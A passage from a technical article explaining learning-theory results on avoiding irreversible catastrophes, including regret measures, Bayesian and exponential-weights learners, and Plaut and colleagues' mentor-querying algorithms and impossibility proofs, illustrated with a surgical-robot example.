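A Bayesian agent, which starts with a probability for each possible environment and maximizes its expected reward, may sensibly stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 0.5 to the second action never giving a reward, and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per round. At the start, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a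 failed try in round 100, the probability that it will never give a reward is 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.455. The agent then gives up on the second action and never finds out if its rewards start in round 200. The same reasoning can keep an agent away from a dangerous action, but only if the agent's initial probabilities make the danger plausible enough.

### Making only a few mistakes

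The results so far depend on an unlimited number of dangerous tries, but some learners make only a limited number of mistakes however long they run. Suppose one of 32 candidate policies always chooses the safe action, and the learner finds out after each round which action was safe. It can follow the majority of the remaining candidates and discard those that were wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most five mistakes. Its additive regret therefore stays below a fixed limit for any T, which is much better than growing as √T or even ln T. But if each mistake has a 50% risk of catastrophe, the probability of surviving five is $0.5^5$, or about 0.03.

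In the two-action example at the start, a learner can even limit its expected total risk to 0.5 by picking an action at random, staying with it until it causes a catastrophe, and then switching permanently. Half the time it starts with the risky action, which it uses 100 times on average, for an expected total risk of 1. The explorer's total risk was 10 and the committer's 5,000, so this learner is by far the best of the three by the additive measure. But its survival probability is 0.5, the same as the committer's, because it switches only after a catastrophe.

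A mistake bound guarantees a high probability of survival if each mistake is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. With at most M mistakes and a risk of at most r for each, the learner survives with probability at least $(1-r)^M$. Guaranteeing a 99% chance of survival over five mistakes requires r to be at most about 0.002. When the number of mistakes stays fixed as T grows, the survival probability can approach 1 only if the risk of each mistake shrinks toward zero.

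### Weighting policies by their record

Another possible remedy is to apply a no-regret algorithm, such as exponential weights, directly to the product by defining a policy's loss in each round as −ln μ, where μ is its payoff. The learner must see every policy's payoff after each round, which isn't realistic, but this case shows what the method could achieve with ideal feedback.

Suppose there are N policies, and the learner's actions don't affect their payoffs in later rounds. Write $\mu_t(i)$ for the payoff of policy i in round t. Every policy starts with weight 1, and after each round the learner multiplies its weight by its payoff. The weight of policy i before round t is therefore its survival probability so far:

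$$w_t(i) = \mu_1(i)\,\mu_2(i)\cdots\mu_{t-1}(i).$$

In each round the learner draws a policy with probability proportional to its weight. If $W_t$ is the sum of all weights before round t, the learner's chance of surviving that round is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{w_t(i)}{W_t}\,\mu_t(i) = \frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}.$$

When these chances are multiplied together, each intermediate sum cancels, and since $W_1 = N$ the result is

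$$\frac{W_2}{W_1}\cdot\frac{W_3}{W_2}\cdots\frac{W_{T+1}}{W_T} = \frac{W_{T+1}}{N} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mu_1(i)\cdots\mu_T(i).$$

The learner's probability of survival is therefore at least 1/N of the best policy's. Equivalently, its regret in log survival probability is at most ln N, however long the run. This would be an excellent bound for a forecaster, because a fixed regret becomes negligible when averaged over many rounds. But with 100 policies, it guarantees the learner only 1% of the best policy's chance of survival.

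The right-hand side is also the survival probability of a learner that picks one of the N policies at random at the start and follows it forever. The two learners are equivalent because survival is evidence about which policy was picked. If the learner that never switches has survived so far, the probability that it is following policy i is proportional to $w_t(i)$, and exponential weights draws policy i with the same probability. Exponential weights therefore has the same chance of survival as a learner that observes no payoffs, even though it needs to observe all of them.

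Observed payoffs can still help in easy cases. If one of 100 policies is perfectly safe and the other 99 each have a 0.01 probability of catastrophe in every round, exponential weights survives a long run with probability close to 0.01. A learner that switches after the first round to the policy with the best payoff survives with probability 0.99. But no learner can guarantee more than 1/N of the best policy's survival probability. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem with N doors, N policies choose N different actions in the first round, and all but one of the actions are certainly fatal. If each action is equally likely to be the safe one, a learner without further information survives with probability at most 1/N.

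### Nash regret

Low Nash regret requires only that the geometric mean of the payoffs be close to the best action's payoff, so an algorithm can have low Nash regret and still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long run. The algorithms that achieve low Nash regret also explore heavily.

The first version of the algorithm by Barman and colleagues starts by choosing actions at random for $16\sqrt{kT\log T/\log k}$ rounds. With two actions and a million rounds, this phase lasts about 101,000 rounds. If one action is safe and the other has a risk of 0.01, the learner survives the phase with probability about $10^{-220}$. If the learner uses only the safe action afterwards, the geometric mean over the whole run is still 0.9995. Even if the second action is always fatal, so that the learner has a 1/2 chance of surviving each round of the first phase, the Nash regret is only about 0.07,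 and it goes to zero as T grows.

Barman and colleagues show that Nash regret can expose some dangerous behavior that average regret misses. In their example, one of two actions has a payoff of 1 and the other has a payoff of $(2e)^{-T}$, which is practically zero. UCB uses the bad action at least log T times, and its Nash regret is at least 1 − 1/T, almost as high as possible. But this result depends on the bad action's payoff being exponentially small. If that payoff were 0.5, using the bad action 14 times in a million rounds would lower the geometric mean by only 0.00001, although the survival probability would be 0.00006.

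Ghosh's algorithm for the stricter version of Nash regret also tries every action many times. It cycles through the actions until the rewards from one add up to more than 3,780 ln T, or about 52,000 in a million rounds. No reward exceeds 1, so with two actions the learner must use each at least 52,000 times, however bad it is. Ghosh proves that the minimum payoff, which must be positive, affects only a small term in the regret bound, and only through its logarithm. In simulations with 25 actions and 10,000 rounds, raising the worst action's average payoff from 0.12 to 0.40 made little difference to regret. This is an advantage when the payoffs are benefits to patients, but when the goal is survival, it means that the measure is insensitive to how deadly the worst action is.

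Other kinds of average don't solve the problem either. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2025) studies a family of averages with parameter p. The ordinary average has p = 1, the geometric mean has p = 0, and lower values give more weight to the worst rounds. For any fixed p, a single round with a payoff of 0.5 has less and less effect as the number of rounds T grows. In the limit as p goes to minus infinity, only the worst round counts, so the measure ignores accumulated risk. A learner with a risk of 0.0001 in each of a million rounds would score 0.9999, even though its survival probability is about $10^{-44}$.

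### When standard algorithms are harmless

These failures occur only when some actions can be fatal and the learner doesn't know which. Most applications of bandit algorithms lack at least one of these conditions. Sarkar and colleagues assume that every action has a non-negative average reward, because in a clinical trial or a resource allocation problem someone has usually screened out options that are harmful on average. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) makes the same assumption. This assumption still allows a treatment that is good on average but occasionally fatal, so survival requires much stricter screening.

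The acceptable risk per use depends on how often the learner uses the dangerous actions. If every action could carry the risk, keeping the total risk over a million rounds below 0.01 requires a risk of at most $10^{-8}$ per use. If only an inferior action is dangerous and the learner uses it 111 times, as in the table for Lai and Robbins's limit, the risk per use can be as high as about 0.00009.

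Resets also make exploration harmless if they undo the damage. Knowing the risks does too, because a designer can remove dangerous actions before learning begins and let UCB explore the rest. Plaut and colleagues describe two kinds of prior knowledge in research on constrained MDPs, which add safety limits to the usual goal of high reward. Some researchers assume that the agent knows the exact safety constraint from the start. Others assume that it knows one completely safe policy, and they also reset the agent periodically. The agent can fall back on a known safe policy, but that doesn't show which other policies are safe to try.

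When none of these conditions holds, Cohen and colleagues propose leaving the exploration to someone who already knows how to avoid the worst mistakes. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to a mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. They prove that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the probability of handing over control goes to zero. The mentor must be trusted to avoid danger, because the agent will learn from whatever the mentor tries, but doesn't have to be an expert at earning reward.

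## Why occasional supervision is not enough in general

A learner with a mentor can find out which actions are safe without trying the dangerous ones. But to become self-sufficient, it has to act alone in most rounds, including in situations where it has never seen what the mentor would do. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, then in the worst case the learner's survival probability goes to zero as T grows, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Multiplicative regret then goes to 1, its maximum.

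"Worst case" refers only to the mentor's policy and the payoffs, which can be any that satisfy local generalization. Nothing else is hostile to the learner. There are two actions, each situation is a number drawn uniformly and independently from between 0 and 1, and the payoffs stay the same throughout the run. For every algorithm and every long horizon, some mentor and some payoffs of this kind make survival unlikely. (The printed formula takes the highest survival probability over all such cases, but it must mean the lowest. The highest is 1, since both actions might always be safe.)

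### Dividing the interval into sections

The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into f equal sections and flips a fair coin for each one to decide which action is correct there. The mentor always takes the correct action, which has a payoff of 1. For a situation x, the other action has a payoff of

$$1 - L \times (\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest edge of its section}),$$

where L is the constant from local generalization, here at most 1. The wrong action is therefore harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where its risk is L/(2f). Its average risk is L/(4f). Local generalization permits these risks because any situation in which the mentor acts differently lies beyond an edge, so it is at least as far away as the edge.

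One query reveals the correct action for a whole section but nothing about the other sections, because the coin flips are independent. In a section without queries, the learner can only guess, and it doesn't find out when it has guessed wrong because it never observes payoffs.

The proof depends on choosing the right number of sections. If f equals T, each mistake carries so little risk that the total stays bounded however long the run. A learner that guesses in every round is wrong about half the time, at an average risk of L/(4T) per mistake, so its total risk is about L/8. With L = 1, it survives with probability 0.88. Even a learner that was wrong in every round, and always in the middle of a section, would survive with probability of about $e^{-L/2}$, or 0.61.

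If there are too few sections, the learner can query the mentor the first time it lands in each one and never make a mistake. So f has to be larger than the number of queries, Q, but much smaller than T. Plaut and colleagues use approximately

$$f = \sqrt{Q\,T}.$$

If Q/T goes to zero, then so do Q/f and f/T. Most sections then never get a query, even though the learner visits each of them many times.

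### From guesses to a bound on survival

Once T is large enough for f to be at least 2Q, the proof counts mistakes as follows:

1. At least half of the sections never get a query.
2. In each of these, the action that the learner takes more often near the middle is wrong with probability 1/2. With high probability, it is wrong in at least a quarter of them, or f/8 sections.
3. Half of all inputs land in the middle half of their section. With high probability, the f/8 sections together get at least half as many of these inputs as expected, which comes to T/32 rounds.
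4. The learner takes the wrong action in at least half of those rounds, or T/64, each time at a risk of at least L/(4f).

The total risk is therefore at least LT/(256f), and the exponential bound on survival gives

$$\text{survival probability} \le \exp\left(-\frac{L\,T}{256\,f}\right),$$

apart from a small chance that one of the high-probability steps fails. (The published proof carries out the third step for a set of sections fixed in advance, although which sections go without queries depends on the inputs. Checking every possible set of sections closes this gap, because f is much smaller than T.)

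For example, let L = 1 and suppose the learner makes a million queries in $10^{12}$ rounds. Then f is $10^9$, the exponent is −1000/256, and the survival probability is at most about 0.02. This is an average over the coin flips, so at least one pattern of correct actions must give the learner a survival probability that low. Because the average is 0.02, at most a tenth of the patterns can give a survival probability above 0.2.

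### How long the run has to be

Because f is the square root of QT, the ratio T/f equals $\sqrt{T/Q}$, so the bound depends only on the number of rounds per query, which is a million in the example. With L = 1, the bound falls to 0.5 at about 31,500 rounds per query. A learner that makes $\sqrt{T}$ queries reaches that point after about $10^9$ rounds. A learner that makes $T^{5/6}$ queries, the rate for Plaut and colleagues' algorithm when a single number describes each situation, reaches it only after about $10^{27}$ rounds. For 1,000 queries in a million rounds, the formula gives 0.88, which is too weak to be useful after allowing for the steps that might fail.

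Much of this delay comes from cautious steps in the proof. By a direct estimate, the learner in the trillion-round example guesses nearly every time and is wrong in half the rounds, at an average risk of 1/(4f). Its total risk is then about 125, and its survival probability is about $10^{-54}$.

Fewer and wider sections would do even more damage. If there are only twice as many sections as queries, the learner has to guess in about half the rounds, but each wrong guess is far more costly. The total risk is then about

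$$\frac{L\,T}{32\,Q},$$

or 31,250 in the same example. By this estimate, a learner with 10,000 queries in a million rounds survives with probability of only about 0.05. So although the proved bound matters only for enormous horizons, the danger itself appears much sooner.

Querying at a constant rate doesn't remove the danger either. If the learner queries in a tenth of all rounds and there are again twice as many sections as queries, it has roughly a one-in-four chance of causing a catastrophe. This chance stays about the same in longer runs, because the sections get narrower as the number of queries grows.

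### The same learner judged by its average

The learner in the trillion-round example is excellent by the usual standard of average regret. None of its mistakes has a risk above $5 \times 10^{-10}$, and its average risk per round is about $1.25 \times 10^{-10}$. Even a learner that never queried and took the same action in every round would count as no-regret here, because its average risk would be below L/(2f), which goes to zero as T grows.

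The total risk of 125 shows the danger, whether one adds up the risks or multiplies the chances of survival. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case additive regret and log regret both grow at least in proportion to

$$L\,\sqrt{\frac{T}{Q+1}},$$

where Q is now the largest expected number of queries for any mentor and payoffs.

Counting the learner's mistakes would also show the danger. It takes the wrong action in nearly half of all rounds, which is no better than flipping a coin. If every mistake caused the same loss, as in many standard problems, its average regret would be close to one half.

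### A policy with too much to learn

The learner does so badly because the mentor's policy contains far more information than the learner's queries reveal. With f independent coin flips there are $2^f$ possible policies, and each query reveals the result of at most one flip. In the example, 999 million results are still unknown after a million queries.

A standard measure of this complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the possible policies include every combination of actions. Here it is f, because we can pick one situation from each section and the coins can land in any combination. Because f grows with T, no fixed limit on the VC dimension holds for all horizons. Plaut and colleagues avoid the impossibility result in their positive theorem by assuming a simpler class of policies.

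The growth of f also limits what one can conclude about any particular environment. The theorem compares runs of different lengths, with a finer pattern of correct actions for each longer run. If the pattern stayed the same as the run got longer, the learner could query once in every section and then act alone forever without a mistake. Very fine patterns also seem unlikely in practice. A surgeon might change technique a few times as the width of an artery increases, but not a billion times. The result is a good reason not to rely on local generalization and a perfect mentor alone, but weak evidence that a robot could not learn from a real surgeon.

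### Without local generalization

A simple mentor policy isn't enough either if the risk can change abruptly between similar situations. In a second impossibility result, Plaut and colleagues drop the assumption of local generalization but make the mentor's policy simple. The mentor takes action 1 if the situation lies in a certain interval and action 0 otherwise, so two numbers describe the policy. Situations are again uniform between 0 and 1. Ordinary online learning can handle this class of policies under these conditions, but any learner whose number of queries grows more slowly than T has a worst-case log regret that goes to infinity.

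On its own, that statement would be weak, because log regret is infinite whenever there is any chance of a payoff of zero. The proof establishes something stronger, which is that the probability of a catastrophe goes to 1. It gives the mentor's action a payoff of 1 and the other action a payoff of 0, so the learner cannot afford a single mistake. It then divides the interval into f sections as before and picks one at random to be the special section, where the mentor takes action 1. There are only three ways for the learner to survive:

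- It makes a query in the special section. Each query can check only one section, so the chance of this is at most Q/f.
- No situation in the special section ever comes up. This is very unlikely, because the learner visits each section about T/f times.
- It takes action 1 in a section without queries, and that section happens to be the special one. The chance that its first such guess is right is at most 1/(f − Q), and a wrong guess is fatal.

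With 1,000 queries in a million rounds, f is about 31,600, and the three chances total about 3%. So this result applies at a horizon where the first bound was useless.

A learner that never queries and always takes action 0 would make only about 32 mistakes in those million rounds. It would agree with the mentor 99.997% of the time, and its average loss would go to zero as T grew. But its first mistake would be fatal, unlike in the first construction, where the learner was wrong about half the time but each mistake was nearly harmless.

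A medical example is a drug that is harmless to almost everyone but kills patients whose level of some protein falls within a narrow range that nobody has identified. Local generalization rules out such an abrupt jump in risk. If the danger instead increased gradually from the edges, with L = 1, the total risk of always taking action 0 in the million-round example would be only about 0.00025.

A learner that can abstain (do nothing) instead of asking for help also needs familiar situations to start from. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that has no mentor and can either abstain or follow a policy it learned earlier. If every situation is far from the ones it knows, the learner cannot safely find out where the policy works, and even sublinear regret is impossible.

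## How a learner can push the total risk toward zero

One of the impossibility results in the previous section relies on a mentor whose policy is too complicated to learn, and the other relies on risks that change sharply between similar situations. A designer may be able to exclude each of these. If the mentor's policy is simple enough and local generalization holds, Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner can bring both its total regret and the share of rounds in which it queries the mentor toward zero as the horizon T grows. Their learner tries to predict the mentor's action and asks for help whenever it has no similar case to support the prediction.

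### The algorithm

Suppose a surgical robot has to close arteries, with widths scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The supervising surgeon clamps arteries narrower than 0.6 and stitches wider ones. The robot knows that the surgeon switches technique at some width, but it doesn't know which width.

For the predictions, the robot uses Hedge, a version of exponential weights that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997. Each weight belongs to a candidate policy, such as "stitch above 0.55". Before the first round, the learner lists finitely many candidates, gives each a weight of 1, and fixes a query probability p and a distance δ. Each round then goes as follows:

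1. With probability p, the learner asks the mentor about the present situation, whether or not it needs help. It lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently, and proposes the action of a candidate that agrees with the mentor.
2. If it didn't ask, it draws a candidate at random in proportion to the weights and proposes that candidate's action.
3. It looks through its stored cases for the nearest one in which the mentor took the proposed action. If that case is farther away than δ, or there is none, the learner asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the new case.
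4. If the case is within δ, the learner takes the proposed action.

For a million rounds, the published settings are p = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001. With these settings, there are about 100,000 random queries, and each one reduces the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the surgeon by about 0.7%. If all widths are equally likely, the candidate "stitch above 0.61" disagrees with the surgeon in about 1,000 of these queries, and its weight ends up below 0.001. The weight of "stitch above 0.7" falls to about $10^{-31}$.

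Hedge can still make bad proposals, especially early on, and step 3 catches the dangerous ones. If the robot proposes to stitch an artery of width 0.3, it finds no stored case of stitching near that width, because the surgeon never stitches arteries that narrow, so it asks. Stored cases of clamping near 0.3 don't count. If it proposes to stitch an artery of width 0.59996 and has seen the surgeon stitch one of width 0.60001, it goes ahead. Stitching is wrong here too, but by local generalization it is nearly as safe as the right action. The robot can act wrongly only within 0.0001 of a width at which the surgeon changes technique.

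### Which policies the learner can predict

Hedge can do well only if some candidate is close to the mentor's policy. For the surgeon, 10,000 evenly spaced thresholds are enough. The closest one is within 0.00005 of the true threshold, so if all widths are equally likely, it disagrees with the surgeon on at most about 50 of a million arteries.

In general, the length of the list depends on d, the VC dimension from the previous section. For thresholds it is 1, because two arteries never allow every combination of actions: no threshold policy stitches the narrower one and clamps the wider one. For any class with VC dimension d, there is a list of at most

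$$(41/\varepsilon)^d$$

candidates such that every policy in the class disagrees with one of them on at most a fraction ε of all situations.

An adversary could still choose every round's input from a small fraction of all situations. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that inputs are σ-smooth, meaning that no region is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. With σ = 0.1, the input in each round has at most a 0.1% chance of falling in a region that contains 0.01% of all widths.

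The guarantee also holds for arbitrary inputs if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner even though some policy in the class is always right. Thresholds have an infinite Littlestone dimension because the adversary can always choose a width between the widest artery labeled "clamp" and the narrowest labeled "stitch", wait for the learner's prediction, and declare the other technique correct.

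### The number of mistakes times the cost of one

The learner makes a mistake in a round if it proposes a different action from the mentor's. In rounds without a mistake, it does what the mentor would do and loses nothing. It also loses nothing if it makes a mistake but then asks for help in step 3.

Suppose the learner goes ahead in situation s and makes a mistake. The mentor must have taken the same action in a stored situation s′ within δ of s. Local generalization then implies that this action is at most Lδ worse in s than the mentor's choice there. This holds even if the learner doesn't know L.

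The number of mistakes depends on Hedge. Matteo Russo and colleagues proved in 2024 that with N candidates and random queries at rate p, the expected number of mistakes exceeds the best candidate's by at most

$$\frac{2\ln N}{p^2}.$$

Plaut and colleagues set $p = 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon T}$, which turns this into $2\varepsilon T \ln N$. The best candidate's own mistakes are also of order εT, up to logarithms and a factor of 1/σ. Combining the two parts gives

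$$\text{multiplicative regret} \;\le\; \text{sum of shortfalls} \;\le\; (\text{number of mistakes}) \times L\delta.$$

The first inequality is Lemma B.3 applied to the reduced payoffs, as described in the section on multiplying survival chances. The second holds because only mistakes can cause a shortfall.

The settings also have to keep the number of queries low. There are about pT random queries. The queries from step 3 are harder to count, because the cases they store can lie within δ of each other. If the robot keeps proposing to stitch arteries of width about 0.3, it will ask every time, however many cases of clamping it has stored near that width.

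Plaut and colleagues therefore split these queries by whether the proposal was right. The queries with wrong proposals can't outnumber the mistakes. Among those with right proposals, any two stored cases with the same action are more than δ apart, since otherwise the earlier one would have supported the later proposal. If n numbers describe a situation, only about $1/\delta^n$ such cases fit into an n-dimensional space of unit size. The paper sets $\delta = \varepsilon^{1/n}$, so this count is about 1/ε for each action.

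### What the rates mean for a million rounds

The published choice of ε is $T^{-2n/(2n+1)}$. In one dimension with T = 1,000,000, that gives ε = 0.0001. If we ignore constants and logarithms and set L = 1, the learner makes about εT = 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 to the risk. With a perfectly safe mentor, the total risk is about 0.01. The learner makes about 100,000 random queries and about 10,000 more in unfamiliar situations.

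The table shows the same calculation for situations that take more numbers to describe. The last column gives the horizon at which the total risk would fall to 0.01.

| Dimensions | Mistakes | Cost of each | Total risk | Random queries, share of rounds | Rounds needed for a total risk of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 16 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 25% | 10¹⁰ |
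| 5 | 3.5 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 53% | 10²² |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 72% | 10⁴² |

In ten dimensions, the learner asks in about 72% of rounds, and its total risk can still be as high as one half. It makes fewer mistakes than in one dimension because it asks so often, but each mistake can be far more dangerous because situations 0.27 apart now count as similar. The bound for unfamiliar situations adds roughly 520,000 queries, so the two bounds together exceed the number of rounds.

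At these settings the random query rate is always the square root of the total risk. A designer who can allow more queries can choose a smaller ε. In one dimension, asking at random in 20% of rounds instead of 10% cuts the number of mistakes from 100 to 25 and the risk each one adds from 0.0001 to 0.000025, so the total risk falls by a factor of 16.

The constants matter too. For thresholds, the general formula allows a list of 410,000 candidates, and Russo's bound, including its factor of 2 and logarithm, then allows about 2,600 mistakes instead of 100. That raises the bound on total risk from 0.01 to 0.26, not counting the best candidate's own mistakes. These are worst-case bounds, and the robot in the example should do much better because it can act wrongly only within 0.0001 of the surgeon's threshold, where only about 200 of a million uniformly distributed arteries fall.

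The algorithm doesn't contradict the previous section because the number of mistakes grows with d. With 100,000 queries in a million rounds, the first impossibility proof divides the interval into about 316,000 sections, so d is about 316,000. At 100 mistakes for each unit of d, the bound allows over 30 million mistakes in a million rounds, so it guarantees nothing.

The bounds so far are for a choice between two actions. With more than two, the learner can run one copy of the algorithm for each action to predict whether the mentor would take that action. The learner acts if no copy asks for help and at least one predicts yes, and otherwise it asks the mentor. This multiplies the bounds on regret and queries by the number of actions.

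### A simpler method for one dimension

When a single number describes each situation, Plaut and colleagues have another algorithm that works for any sequence of inputs and doesn't use Hedge. In the surgeon example, the robot could divide the range of artery widths into 20,000 equal intervals. The first time an artery falls into an interval, the robot asks what to do, and it copies the answer for later arteries there. After 50 rounds in the same interval, it cuts the interval in half and asks again in each half.

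Only an interval that contains the surgeon's threshold can produce wrong actions. With L = 1, each wrong action adds at most 1/20,000 to the total risk, so the first 50 add at most 0.0025. The next 50 add at most half as much because the interval is half as wide, and so on. The total risk is therefore at most 0.005, however an adversary chooses the arteries. The learner makes at most 100,000 queries. Unlike the figures in the table, both bounds include all constants.

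No learner can learn this class of policies against an adversary in the standard model, because the adversary can force a mistake in every round. It can still do so here by choosing widths ever closer to 0.6, but each mistake adds less risk as the widths approach 0.6. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether every class with a finite VC dimension is learnable in their model when inputs are arbitrary.

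### From one algorithm to three reductions

An early version of the first paper ended with the open problem of finding a learner that earns high reward with few queries in an MDP with traps and no resets. The sequel solves this problem for a suitable class of policies. It also replaces the single algorithm with three reductions that each turn a guarantee for one kind of problem into a guarantee for another.

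The first reduction starts from any learner that does well when it sees the right answer in every round. Plaut and colleagues show it the answer only in randomly chosen rounds, k of them on average. Because these rounds are a fair sample, a learner that makes M mistakes in them makes about (T/k) × M mistakes over all T rounds.

Standard algorithms typically have an M of about $\sqrt{k}$, which would be too large. Because the mentor's policy belongs to the class the learner is considering, some candidate is always or almost always right, so the learner can penalize candidates much more harshly. In the sequel's version of exponential weights, a single disagreement with the mentor removes 63% of a candidate's weight. This reduces M to about d log k, plus 1/σ for smooth inputs.

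In the second reduction, the learner follows this default method in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones, as in steps 3 and 4 above. The default method learns only from the random queries, because the other queries come disproportionately from unfamiliar situations and so are not a fair sample. Total regret is again at most the number of mistakes times Lδ.

The sequel's learner needs fewer queries to be equally safe. The table compares settings for a million rounds in one dimension, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The last two rows apply the sequel's general bound to settings other than the published ones.

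| Method | Random queries | Distance δ | Mistakes | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Sequel, published settings | 31,600 | 0.001 | 32 | 0.03 |
| Sequel, first paper's settings | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Sequel, fewer random queries | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 |

Unfamiliar situations add about 1,000 queries if δ is 0.001 and about 10,000 if δ is 0.0001. The last row therefore reaches the first paper's total risk with about 20,000 queries instead of 110,000. Adding dimensions is still a problem, since in ten dimensions the published settings give a total risk of about 0.53 and random queries in about 53% of rounds.

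### Log regret and payoffs of zero

The sequel and the final version of the first paper both bound log regret, which remains informative when the mentor is unlikely to survive. In the earlier example, where the mentor has a 1% risk per round and the learner has 2%, both are practically certain to fail, but log regret is about 100.

The price is the positive minimum payoff $\mu_0$ that any bound on log regret needs. Here the bound is

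$$\text{log regret} \;\le\; \frac{L\delta \times (\text{expected number of mistakes})}{\mu_0}.$$

Plaut and colleagues define $\mu_0$ over all possible situations and actions, including actions the learner never takes. If a robot could cut an artery and death would be certain, it would violate the assumption even if it never made the cut. The final version of the first paper requires a positive minimum only for the mentor, which is enough once δ is small. For example, if the mentor's payoff is always at least 0.9 and a mistake lowers the payoff by at most 0.0001, the learner's payoff is always at least 0.8999.

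The additive bound needs no such minimum. By Lemma B.3, neither does a bound on the plain difference between the two survival probabilities.

### Why a vanishing total leads to high reward

The third reduction is about a learner in an MDP that has to earn reward between 0 and 1 in each round and may fall into traps. The mentor has a separate run, so a wrong turn into Hell costs the learner almost T. The learner itself doesn't change. Suppose it guarantees additive regret of at most R in the catastrophe model, for all payoffs that satisfy local generalization. According to Theorem 8 in the sequel, its regret in the MDP is then at most

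$$(T+1)\,R.$$

The proof splits regret into two parts by imagining that the mentor takes over in each state the learner reaches. One part is the reward the learner loses by taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same states. Using the reward as the payoff in the catastrophe model shows that this part is at most R.

The other part, the reward that the learner loses by being in worse states than the mentor, is harder to bound because one bad action can affect every later round. To bound it, Plaut and colleagues take any set of states for each round and define an action's payoff as the probability that it leads into that round's set. The learner's additive regret for these payoffs measures how much less likely its actions are to lead into the sets than the mentor's actions would be.

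The learner never observes payoffs, so its behavior can't depend on which sets we pick, and the total is at most R for every choice. Therefore, in any round, the chance that the learner is in a given set of states differs by at most R from the chance that the mentor is there in its own run. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, worse states reduce the learner's reward by at most R per round on average, or TR over the run.

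"Heaven or Hell" shows why the factor T is unavoidable. If the learner has a 1% chance of choosing Hell and otherwise copies the mentor, its additive regret in the catastrophe model can be as low as 0.01. But in the MDP it has a 1% chance of losing almost a million rounds of reward, which is an average loss of nearly 10,000 rounds.

The average regret per round in the MDP is therefore about R, the total regret in the catastrophe model. If R goes to zero, regret in the MDP is sublinear even with traps. If R stays constant at, say, 0.5, the theorem allows the learner to lose half of all reward, as it would by choosing at random between Heaven and Hell. If R grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the bound exceeds the maximum possible loss. With the sequel's published settings, R is about 0.03 for a million rounds in one dimension, so the MDP regret is about 32,000, roughly the same as the number of queries.

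Local generalization has to hold for the transition probabilities: if the learner copies an action the mentor took in a similar state, the distribution of next states must be nearly the same as if the mentor had acted in the current state. The reward can differ sharply between similar states. A second version of the theorem assumes the learner loses a full unit of reward for every mistake, which adds only about 32 to the 32,000.

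Smoothness is a strong condition in an MDP. If a robot's last move exactly determines its next position, all the probability falls on one state, which is rarely compatible with smooth inputs. Without smooth inputs, the guarantee requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which even thresholds don't have.

### Whether the product matters

The first paper proves the same bound for the same algorithm whether payoffs are added or multiplied (Theorems 5.2 and 5.3), and the third reduction starts from the additive bound. One could object that the product is unnecessary to the theory, since a designer who had never thought of multiplying payoffs could have built the same learner.

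The objection is correct about the algorithm, which never multiplies payoffs. The proof uses the product only through Lemma B.3. When a guarantee keeps the total risk at or below 0.01, the total is very close to the chance of catastrophe, so the choice of objective hardly matters.

But the designer would also need a reason to ask for a total that goes to zero, such as wanting to survive the whole run. Hedge with random queries makes 100 mistakes in a million rounds, and if each has a 50% risk of being fatal, the survival probability is about $10^{-30}$. The check for similar cases reduces the guaranteed total from 100 to 0.01. By the usual additive standard, this check would be unnecessary, because the average loss from 100 mistakes is at most 0.0001 per round, even if every mistake is fatal.

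A designer could also require the total risk to approach zero just to limit the total amount of irreversible damage, without considering survival. This would lead to the same algorithm, because the algorithm follows from the requirement, whatever the reason for it. The multiplicative objective is one good reason to impose that requirement.

### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee can only be as good as the mentor. The mentor also has to answer before the learner acts and follow the same policy throughout, even for the hundred-thousandth artery.

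The learner has to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's. Suppose the surgeon also clamps arteries between 0.80 and 0.81, and none of the candidate policies allows for this. Hedge will then keep proposing the wrong technique in about 1% of rounds. Step 3 still catches nearly all of these proposals, because the robot has no cases of stitching inside that range. The robot goes ahead without asking only within 0.0001 of the range's edges, or in about 200 of a million rounds, which adds at most 0.02 to the total risk. But it asks about the rest of the range forever, so it never becomes fully self-sufficient.

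Errors in detecting unfamiliar situations are more serious. The learner must reliably find out how far the present situation is from the nearest relevant case, though it doesn't need an explicit numerical description of each situation. If Hedge makes 100 mistakes and the detector wrongly treats 1% of those situations as familiar, the learner goes ahead with one wrong action on average, and nothing limits how dangerous that action is. Plaut and colleagues compare their assumption to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, which they call a major open problem.

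Even with a perfect detector, someone has to know L to turn the guarantee into a number. In the one-dimensional example, raising L from 1 to 100 raises the total risk from 0.01 to 1, but the learner behaves the same way. Watching the learner therefore can't reveal that the assumed value of L is too low.

The number of dimensions is probably the biggest practical obstacle. If each situation took 1,000 numbers to describe, the sequel's learner would query at random in more than 99% of a million rounds. Far fewer numbers may be enough to capture the relevant differences between situations, but then the designer has to find that shorter description or a detector that behaves as if it had one. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the learner recorded cases at the start, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with queries.

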